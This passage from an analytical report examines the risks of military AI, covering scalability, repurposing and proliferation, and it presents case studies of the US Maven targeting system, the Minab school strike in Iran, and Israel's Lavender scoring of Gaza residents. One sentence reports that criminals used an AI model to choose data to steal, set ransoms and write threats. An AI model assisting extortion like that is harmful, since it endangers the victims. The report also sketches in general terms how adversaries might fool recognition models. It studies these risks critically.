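# Military AI that scales, can be repurposed and spreads widely: risks to peace, security and stability

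## The three properties of AI and the three levels of risk

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to turn data into predictions, recommendations, text or decisions. Some of it is decades old. Since the 1980s, more than forty states have fielded warship guns that automatically detect and destroy incoming missiles. Newer systems mostly use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer, and they have many uses besides weapons. *Responsible by Design* (2025), by the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), lists uses that include a British tool that checks recruits' medical records and a Russian drone that can still attack after it loses contact with its operator. GC REAIM is a panel of specialists in law, strategy, ethics and computing that the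 Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023.

Whether a military AI system endangers peace depends partly on what it does and partly on features it shares with many other such systems. AI tends to be cheaper to copy, easier to repurpose and more widely held than advanced weapons have usually been.

### Scalability, repurposability and wide distribution

Scalability means that the owner of a finished system can copy it, or run it many more times, at little extra cost and with few extra people. A supermarket with face-recognition software on one camera can run it on fifty without hiring fifty guards. Brundage and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used a similar example and worked out what scalability means for attackers, who normally have to choose between reach and quality. A fraudster can send one crude email to a million people, or study ten victims and write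 to each in the voice of a friend. Software that does the studying and writing weakens that trade-off, so it becomes worthwhile to attack people who would previously have taken too much work. Armies face a similar trade-off between reach and quality when they select targets.

Repurposability, or dual use, means that people can adapt a system built for one use, often civilian, to another, including military use. A drone that delivers parcels to doorsteps, for example, needs little change to deliver explosives. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) write in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the US Office of Technology Assessment coined "dual-use" in the 1990s for the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction. The term has since come to cover almost any benign technology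 that also has a harmful use.

Wide distribution means that many states, companies, groups and individuals can get AI models, parts and know-how. A student with a good laptop can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it the same evening. As early as 2018, Brundage and colleagues observed that researchers reproduced many of each other's new algorithms within days or weeks, and that many papers came with their source code.

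A fighter aircraft has none of these properties. The hundredth costs nearly as much as the ninety-ninth and needs its own pilot and mechanics, airlines have no use for one, and few states can build them. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because reactors and bombs share much of their technology. But a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large industrial plants to produce and which inspectors can weigh, while copying a model file requires no such materials or plants.

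Software can be copied freely, unlike drones, explosives and powerful computers. GC REAIM judges that only a handful of states could join a race for AI of human-level generality, because the hardware, energy and experts cost so much. It also expects armed forces to differ greatly in what they can build and use. Finished models and published methods therefore spread widely, but the capacity to train the next leading model spreads much less.

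People also turned civilian goods to war before AI. Ten years before the SIPRI study, for example, Toyota found that its pick-up trucks had become the favourite vehicle of the Islamic State group. Boulanin and colleagues accept the parallel but give three reasons why AI goes further: it lowers the skill an attacker needs, it lets the attacker work at a larger scale, and it may open new ways of doing harm. For the lower skill threshold, they cite a real case in which criminals used Anthropic's model Claude to choose what data to steal, set the ransoms and write the threats. Their example of a new kind of harm comes from an experiment in which researchers used generative AI to design toxic molecules.

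The properties matter most in combination. If a system is easy to obtain, more actors can carry out attacks that only a few could before. If it also scales, each of them can attack more often.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Brundage and colleagues named six security-relevant properties of AI. The other three are that AI can outperform people, that it puts distance between attackers and their victims, and that it has its own weaknesses, such as images that look ordinary to a person but fool the machine. They covered only deliberate harm, which excluded two problems they considered urgent: competitors who cut corners on safety, and conflicts that spiral because autonomous weapons react ever faster. This is a large omission for military AI, because two governments can stumble into a war that neither wants.

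In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) add structural risk to the two familiar categories of misuse risk and accident risk. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice. Accident risk comes from systems that behave in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, so that even competent and well-meaning leaders come under pressure to take dangerous steps.

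Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War as an illustration. On one prominent interpretation, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, yet they helped to widen the war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. A modern counterpart would be a state that uses AI to analyse sensor data and track a rival's missile submarines. The rival, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and a nuclear war could follow even though no AI system fired a weapon. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

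Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an accident. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing their unit. Better vision software would not have helped much. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, described a similar pressure in the military. He thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and left it at a disadvantage. If every side reasons this way, one side's suspicion that another is developing these weapons is enough to lead them all to do so.

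The categories are useful because each kind of risk needs a different remedy. Restricting access helps prevent misuse and testing helps prevent accidents, but neither does much about structural risks. Reducing those requires agreement among several actors, because a change in one actor's behaviour barely reduces the danger.

Boulanin and colleagues applied the scheme to civilian AI in 2025 and changed the boundaries between its categories. They count as accidental some harms from technology that works as it should, such as the warming caused by car engines, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe would presumably call structural. They also define misuse as use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable. This definition works for a hobby drone whose manufacturer opposes its use in combat, but it works poorly when a company sells a targeting system to an army and the army uses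 it to attack unlawfully, since targeting was the product's purpose. The looser 2019 test, unethical use, seems better for military systems.

### The strategic, operational and individual levels

Harms can be classified by whom or what they affect, as well as by how they come about. The strategic level covers effects on relations between states: deterrence, escalation, arms competition and the spread of weapons. The operational level covers how forces plan and fight, including system failures and unlawful or mistaken attacks. The individual level covers effects on particular people, whether they operate the systems, become targets or supply the data.

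Military doctrine uses "operational" more narrowly, for the campaign level between strategy and tactics. Tactics covers single battles and engagements, so a drone crew that hits the wrong van has made a tactical error in doctrinal terms. In the wider sense that suits a discussion of risk, the error is operational, and it is also individual for the people in the van.

Other researchers have divided the risks in similar ways. In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas separated the risks of the technology, which included unsafe behaviour, cyberattacks on AI systems and poor interaction between people and machines, from its risks to global security, which included miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. She gave the technology's scalability, ease of access and growing ubiquity as reasons for international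 concern, a list similar to the one Brundage and colleagues made in 2018. They wanted to stop malicious actors, while she wanted to prepare measures that build confidence between states. GC REAIM instead sorts risks by context: peace and security, armed conflict, and uses beyond armed conflict, such as border control and law enforcement.

Puscas stressed that risks feed one another, and harm spreads from one level to another. GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025, gives the example of a system that mistakes friendly troops for the enemy. The error immediately kills soldiers, but it can also escalate a conflict and damage trust within an alliance. Researchers have studied the levels unevenly, though. British ministries commissioned RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024) knowing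 that much earlier work had dealt with the tactical level or with non-military topics. Claims about deterrence and escalation therefore tend to rest on less evidence than claims about a particular system's errors.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the law

Public debate often fails to distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous weapon systems. A decision-support system analyses data and offers information or recommendations to a human who decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had decision-support systems since the 1970s, when engineers built them from elaborate decision trees. GC REAIM divides their functions into describing a situation, predicting what may happen and prescribing what to do. Singapore's armed forces are introducing a command system that matches weapons to targets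 and proposes strike options. Israel's Harpy, by contrast, is an autonomous weapon, a munition that loiters in the air and finds and destroys enemy radars.

In practice, the line between human and machine control can blur. Some drones let an operator choose the target but finish the attack on their own if the radio link fails. A commander who approves every recommendation without checking it has left the decision to the software, even if official procedure assigns it to the commander. The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

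International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies whatever technology is used. Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Necessity permits only the means needed to weaken the enemy's forces. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Humanity limits suffering and protects everyone who falls into enemy hands. Commanders must also take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to avoid or at least minimise harm to them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, obliges its parties to conduct a legal review of whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare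 is lawful. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

Much of this law depends on what people expected and what they could feasibly have checked. A wrong output from a machine is therefore not enough to determine whether anyone broke the law. That also depends on what the commander knew about the system's error rate and how much time there was to verify the target. Article 36 plainly covers autonomous weapons, but it covers software that just makes recommendations only if the software counts as a means or method of warfare.

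### The claimed benefits

Governments want these systems for several reasons. Faster processing of sensor data could give leaders earlier warning of an attack and more time to think. Better analysis of imagery could make strikes more precise and reduce harm to civilians and friendly troops, and software could help commanders estimate collateral damage before they approve an attack. AI could monitor weapon stockpiles continuously and give inspectors better evidence that states are keeping arms control agreements. GC REAIM also cites more efficient intelligence work, clearer records of who did what, and deterrence, arguing that advanced technology in responsible hands may restrain aggressors.

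Nearly all of these are claims about what AI may do. Precision is the benefit most relevant to civilians, but GC REAIM itself reports that systems that could in theory support legal compliance have repeatedly been associated with failures in practice, including civilians misclassified as combatants. Other benefits have corresponding risks. Faster computing that gives one side more warning gives its opponent less time to respond, and an arsenal that deters an aggressor can also speed up an arms race. Verification has no such obvious risk, which makes it perhaps the most attractive benefit on the list, but it depends on states agreeing to the monitoring.

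### Whether "AI" is too broad a category

A more basic complaint is that general statements about military AI, favourable or not, are worth little. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) survey military systems ranging from face recognition and target recommendation through drone swarms to logistics and office administration, and find that the problems of one often do not carry over to another. They conclude that people should not discuss, criticise or regulate "AI" as such, but should say which system they mean and what it is for. They borrow the defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison of AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than to a discrete technology such as the aeroplane.

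Diplomacy has made the difficulty more pressing. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin) describes how, during 2025, talks on autonomous weapons expanded from Geneva to New York and the UN Secretary-General published a first report on military AI as a whole. Even the meaning of "military" is unsettled, since UNIDIR (2025) found that for some countries the military domain includes policing, border control and the fight against organised crime.

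GC REAIM had already proposed ranking uses by four criteria to narrow the field. The criteria are how far a use differs from civilian ones, whether failure could kill people or do other grave damage, how heavily the system relies on machine learning, and how easily a fault would cascade into other activities. A selection of its ratings shows how widely they vary.

| Military activity | Distinct from civilian use | Safety-critical | Reliance on machine learning | Risk of cascading faults |
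|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command, control and communications | High | High | High | High |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Moderate to high | High | High | High |
| Training | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Logistics | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Health and medicine | Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Personnel and legal work | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Weapons and cyber operations also rate high on every criterion, and together with command and intelligence they are the commission's top priorities. This answers part of the complaint, since it keeps recruitment tools out of arguments about missiles. But the ratings are the commissioners' collective judgement, not measurements, and they apply to whole activities, which are much broader than the specific systems that Wood and colleagues want people to name. The criterion of distinctness from civilian use could also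 understate the risk of repurposing. A commercial language model in an intelligence unit could score low on it because civilians use the same product, even though the ease of moving it from an office to an army is one reason to worry about it.

The three properties also vary in degree from system to system. A navy that copies the software of a ship's missile-defence gun gains nothing until it buys another gun, whereas a program that ranks targets from data an army already holds needs only more computing time to scale up.

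## Maven Smart System: faster target selection for a whole army

The Maven Smart System is the main software that US forces use to find targets and match them with weapons. It is a decision-support system made by Palantir, an American data-analysis company. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to the Pentagon research official James Mazol, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

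### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven started in 2017 because the Pentagon had more drone video than its analysts could watch. Some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock, and nobody ever looked at the footage. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Washington think tank CSIS illustrates the problem with an estimate from the satellite company Maxar. Its technology chief said in 2022 that one analyst would need about 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, put Marine colonel Drew Cukor in charge of a team that would use software for the first review of the footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in.

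Maven moved from surveillance to targeting through its work with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how Cukor turned from the project's first army partner, an intelligence brigade, to the corps's artillery. In an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practised the whole process from finding a target to firing live rounds at it, and developers revised the software in 90-day cycles. The change caused friction because it used money that the intelligence community had planned to spend on analysis. It is also an example of repurposing within a single military, since a tool for reading images came to be used for aiming guns.

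In May 2024, a five-year deal extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, as Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Marine Corps then opened accounts in October to authorised personnel at every level of the commands it listed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

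NATO finalised the purchase of its own version on 25 March 2025, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) by its communications agency, NCIA. A spokesperson for NATO's military headquarters told the defence publisher Janes that the allies considered no other supplier and that the procurement took six months, one of the fastest in the alliance's history. A year later NATO was installing the system in all its operational headquarters.

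Adding users requires few extra staff but more computers. Mazol called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. Scaling up is therefore a little more expensive for an army than for a company that can rent more servers.

### How a target passes through the system

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes US targeting in six steps. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders.

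Suppose the target is a missile launcher. Maven first gathers sensor data. In 2024, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, including drone video, satellite images and radar. A computer-vision model then searches the images and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher. An analyst confirms or rejects the label, and Maven can check the detection against other intelligence before someone nominates it as a target. Next, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft and missiles within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. A person picks one, and the request goes up the chain of command for approval. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. After the strike, Maven helps analysts use new images to assess the damage.

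Maven uses AI for detection, combining data, ranking weapons and assessing damage. Palantir later added large language models, using Anthropic's Claude, though Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over permitted uses. The chatbot lets users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Defense One describes it as an add-on, because Maven could combine data and assess damage before language models existed. CSIS repeats an anonymous official's estimate that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster, but gives no measurements to support this.

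Unlike a launcher, a building does not move, so it usually enters the system from an intelligence database, where someone may have classified it years earlier. The system does not need a recognition model to identify it.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

In the best-known claim about Maven, Probasco says that the corps's targeting cell, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 people, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history.

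That is a hundredfold saving in labour, but the 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps fired at practice targets in exercises it had designed itself. Probasco interviewed participants and watched one exercise but deliberately left out the details of the system, so a reader cannot tell how anyone measured performance or how often either cell chose a wrong target. The corps's commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, but the corps's cell could match the 2003 cell's speed without matching its accuracy.

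Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. If twenty people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Parts of the chain could already move about this fast. In 2024, a general told C4ISRNet that soldiers could pass a target digitally in under a minute.

### The campaign against Iran

The best-documented use of Maven in war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel started striking Iran. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and said on the record that Maven had helped. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to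 help choose weapons.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was more guarded during the campaign. According to DefenseScoop, he said AI tools turn hours or days of work into seconds and promised that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but he did not name any system. Officials have thus confirmed large-scale use of Maven, but none of them revealed how many targets came from the software's own detections, how many came from older databases, or how long anyone spent checking each one.

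CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper, however, put the assault at nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003, fourteen years before Project Maven began, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The number of targets an air force can hit also depends on its aircraft and missiles, so neither ratio measures the effect of the software alone.

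### The school in Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Defense One put the toll at 175. As of September 2026, the Pentagon had not released its investigation, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

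Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials, who agree that the central error was outdated US target data. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the data still listed it as military. Sources gave this explanation in March to Reuters (2026) and the Washington Post, whose report also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

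The label wrongly identifying the school as a barracks was years old, and no published evidence indicates that a recognition algorithm made the mistake. The allegations about Maven concern the later use of that label. Officials involved in the internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Central Command staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale intelligence. It is unclear why they expected that. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence points to its software.

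CNN's sources gave a different account in July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but that senior officials ignored them to move faster.

Human choices matter a great deal in both versions. The administration demanded an overwhelming first day, which cut the time for finalising targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that worked to prevent civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Defense One inferred in March that targets had been selected faster than they were verified. The officials' later remarks about compressed timing support this, but the Pentagon has published no such finding.

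The legal criticism does not depend on what the software did. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence as itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

### What happens to review time

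The number of targets matters even when the software works well, because reviewers have limited time. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets a day and ten people review them, each on an eight-hour shift. Without breaks, they have 4.8 minutes for each target. That is enough time to look at a recent image, the coordinates and the no-strike list, but probably not to find the analyst who wrote the original entry, or to order a new image and wait for it. If a proper check takes half an hour, ten people can check 160 targets a day, and the headquarters would need 63 reviewers to check all 1,000.

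Mistakes also increase with volume. Suppose 1% of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those. At 20 nominations a day, they would miss one wrong target about every 50 days. At 1,000 a day, they would miss one every day, even if the software and the reviewers stayed just as accurate. In practice the reviewers would probably get worse, since haste encourages automation bias.

These figures are invented. In a real campaign, staff can prepare fixed targets long before the war, so they don't have to review the first day's list in a day. But even when a site has been on file for years, as the Minab site had, the extra time helps only if someone uses it to recheck the target.

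### One flaw in many headquarters

Analysts who work separately tend to make different mistakes, so they can correct one another. Shared software weakens this protection. For example, a new type of water tanker might appear in front of fifty headquarters, each with an analyst who has a 2% chance of mistaking it for a missile launcher. If the analysts err independently, on average one of them is wrong and the other forty-nine can object. If they all rely on the same recognition model, and it has the same 2% error rate, there is a 2% chance that every headquarters is wrong at once. The average number of errors is still one, but the errors now happen together, so nobody is left to correct them.

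Such errors are correlated, which makes a second opinion less valuable. Two independent checkers that each have a 2% error rate will both be wrong once in 2,500 cases, but two copies of the same model with that error rate will both be wrong once in 50. A shared database has the same effect, because everyone who consults it gets the same outdated entry. NATO's purchase may extend the problem to allies, who might otherwise have caught an American error with their own systems.

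One partial remedy is to give several firms the same computer-vision task, as the 18th Airborne Corps sometimes did. This preserves some disagreement between the models if the firms trained them on different data. Copying software also spreads repairs as fast as it spreads faults. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some inconsistencies.

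Recognition models are most likely to fail when a scene differs from their training images. A model learns whatever pixel patterns appeared with the label "launcher" in those images, and snow, dust, an odd camera angle or an unfamiliar vehicle can disrupt those patterns. Soldiers in Scarlet Dragon noticed that performance dropped when the weather changed, and operators switched off algorithms that had become less accurate.

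A capable enemy will try to cause such failures. Inflatable decoys can attract missiles, and nets or paint can hide real vehicles. An enemy who obtained a copy of the model could test disguises against it until one worked. The more headquarters use the same model, the more the enemy gains from this effort, because a disguise that fools one will fool them all.

Poor data cause trouble even for a perfect detector. A barracks that becomes a school may keep the same roof.

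### The case that faster analysis improves precision

Supporters of Maven make a serious counterargument that slow targeting was never careful. Cukor recalled in 2026 that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Probasco describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and openings for error. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesperson, told Bloomberg (in an article reprinted by Jewish World Review) that AI does the initial screening so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. A single map showing friendly troops and civilians alongside the target should also prevent some of the mistakes people made when they carried printouts between terminals.

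Minab gives this argument some support. The play markings had been visible from space for eight years. Software that compared the date of each database entry with newer images might have raised an alarm, and Palantir later added a function that does something similar.

The effect on precision depends largely on how commanders use the time they save. In the example above, suppose the software helps reviewers decide 800 easy cases in two minutes each. They can then spend 16 minutes on each of the 200 hard ones, more than three times what they had before. But if a commander instead doubles the nominations to 2,000, the average review time falls to 2.4 minutes. The officials who praised Maven's role in Iran mostly praised speed and volume. CSIS maintains that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it infers this from the interface, which lets people validate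 the AI's labels. The claim about precision is plausible but has not yet been shown to be true, and neither CSIS nor Probasco gives error rates with and without the system.

### Testing, legal review, contracts and tempo

Armed forces have several ways to reduce these risks, and each catches different errors. The most obvious is testing and evaluation. In Scarlet Dragon, a separate contractor, the MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests alongside the 90-day cycles. Such tests can expose a model that fails in fog and, if a team plays an enemy trying to deceive it, can also expose some decoys and disguises that fool it. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study, explain that the formal methods used to verify other systems are hard to apply to machine learning. Testers therefore depend on simulations and field trials, which give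 only a partial picture of how a system might fail. Testing a recognition model would not have saved the school in Minab, because the error was in the database.

Legal review can stop an army from adopting a system that nobody could use lawfully, but Article 36 may not require a review of software that only recommends targets. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the article does not define "new", so it is uncertain when an updated program needs another review. For software on a 90-day update cycle, an approval could be out of date within months. The review also covers the tool in general, while the lawyer in the targeting chain checks individual strikes but uses the same data as everyone else.

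Goussac and Boulanin put most of their hope in procurement, because a contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove. They want states to ask whether they need the AI at all, test suppliers' claims independently, make clear who is responsible for which decision, and publish their expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. The dispute over Minab shows both the value and the limits of this advice. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but some users apparently believed otherwise. Better contract terms will not help much unless training teaches them to the system's users.

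Hurried purchases make independent testing harder. NATO's six-month deal had no competing bids. In an August 2026 draft memo, Feinberg told officials to spend up to $244 million on Palantir's services, mainly to speed up munitions production. The memo named no program or contract. A Pentagon official called such memos routine, but Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Federal News Network in *Pentagon wants to spend millions on Palantir with few details* (2026) that it was alarming that the memo did not mention competition. Goussac and Boulanin found it difficult to establish how states that have sped up their purchases apply their own principles of responsible AI.

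Monitoring in use can catch errors that the tests missed, as when soldiers saw the algorithms struggle with the weather and asked the developers to improve them. It works well for errors that users can see, but damage assessment is a poor guide to whether the target was the right one, because a missile that destroys the wrong building can look like a success from above.

Limits on tempo would address the 4.8 minutes directly. A headquarters could cap the number of nominations per reviewer, or refuse any target whose file nobody has checked for two years. But such rules give up some of the speed that armies buy the software for, and commanders will want to waive them when the pressure is greatest. If CNN's sources are right, US officials set aside the warnings before Minab in much the same way.

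More time alone would not have been enough in that case, because the analyst's 2019 note was in a system that the reviewers' database could not reach. In a 2026 follow-up to Probasco's study, CSET examined ammunition supply and air sortie planning and found that access to data, more than software, was the main obstacle to extending such systems. Much of the data existed only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

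## Lavender: scoring individual people in Gaza

Lavender is software that Israeli military intelligence uses to help find members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two Palestinian armed groups, in the Gaza Strip. The public first heard of it in April 2024, six months into the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, and that officers approved attacks on people's homes with hardly any further checks. The Israeli military says that Lavender is only a database and that human analysts identify every target.

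### From personal data to a score

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, is based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who used AI to find targets during the war. They said the software used data on known members of the two groups to learn which features they shared, then searched for those features in data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, recommends such a system without naming Lavender. The book's examples of features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

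Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with some confirmed militants and many people whose status is unknown. Because it has no confirmed civilians to learn from, the score measures how closely a person resembles the known militants. A score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the person is a militant.

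Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior. The number changed constantly because officers kept changing the threshold. A senior officer whom the report calls B. said that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. B. also said that a broader definition of "Hamas operative" included police officers and civil defence workers.

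About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. According to the officers, the army then let them adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the person was a man, since neither group has women in its armed wing. A separate check on expected civilian deaths followed. A tracking program called Where's Daddy? then alerted officers when the man entered his family home, and the air force usually bombed the house at night.

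Lavender scores individual people, while the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), with which it is often confused, recommends buildings and other physical objects. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) takes its title from figures that Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, gave for target production in Gaza before and during an operation in May 2021. The figures count nominated targets, not air strikes. An analyst can check some of the Gospel's suggestions against a recent image, but can't tell from a photograph whether someone belongs to an armed group, especially when the group's members wear no uniform.

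### The Israeli military's account

The military immediately rejected the report in a statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided.

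A longer explanation from the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives. The IDF says staff regularly update the database and verify its data. Under the intelligence directorate's procedures, inclusion in the database cannot by itself make anyone a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected military advantage of that particular attack against the expected civilian harm. The IDF maintains that the tools generate no strike orders and no new intelligence, and that they reduce errors because analysts see more of the relevant information.

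In October 2026 the military replied to *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor. Ben Kimon (2026) reports the reply's seven points in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The military said that AI had never independently selected targets and that binding directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. It added that most of the film's interviewees knew only the early intelligence stages and were speculating about the rest.

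Much of the military's account is compatible with the officers' account. The military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what people did under pressure in the first weeks of the war. A rule can require independent examination even if people routinely give approval in 20 seconds. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the software estimated who was a militant.

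### What later evidence confirms

The best evidence on that point is a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the AI centre in the military's Unit 8200. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of the lecture, in which he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by how closely they resemble people on lists of known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He did not call the system Lavender, but he described the kind of prediction that the military denied making a year later.

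The Washington Post published its own investigation in December 2024. The legal scholar Renato Wolf cites it alongside +972 Magazine for both the score and the check that a target was male. TRT World's *How Israeli military's AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, a second-hand account by Turkey's state broadcaster, says the Washington Post also reported that soldiers used face recognition to match pictures of people in their homes with the Lavender database. The Jerusalem Post reported that the military told the Washington Post its tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage".

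*NAZA* presents 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence staff, but it corroborates the 2024 report less strongly than that many witnesses normally would, because Abraham also wrote that report. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the witnesses mostly speak about different subjects and that the film-makers didn't give the military a chance to respond before release. Abraham replies that editors at the Guardian, which produced the film, had access to the raw material and that his team verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they discussed.

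Lavender undoubtedly exists and analysts have used it, and it very probably ranked people. The figures of 37,000 people, a 10% error rate and 20 seconds still depend on the testimony of a few officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test such claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

### Why a small error rate can produce many wrong targets

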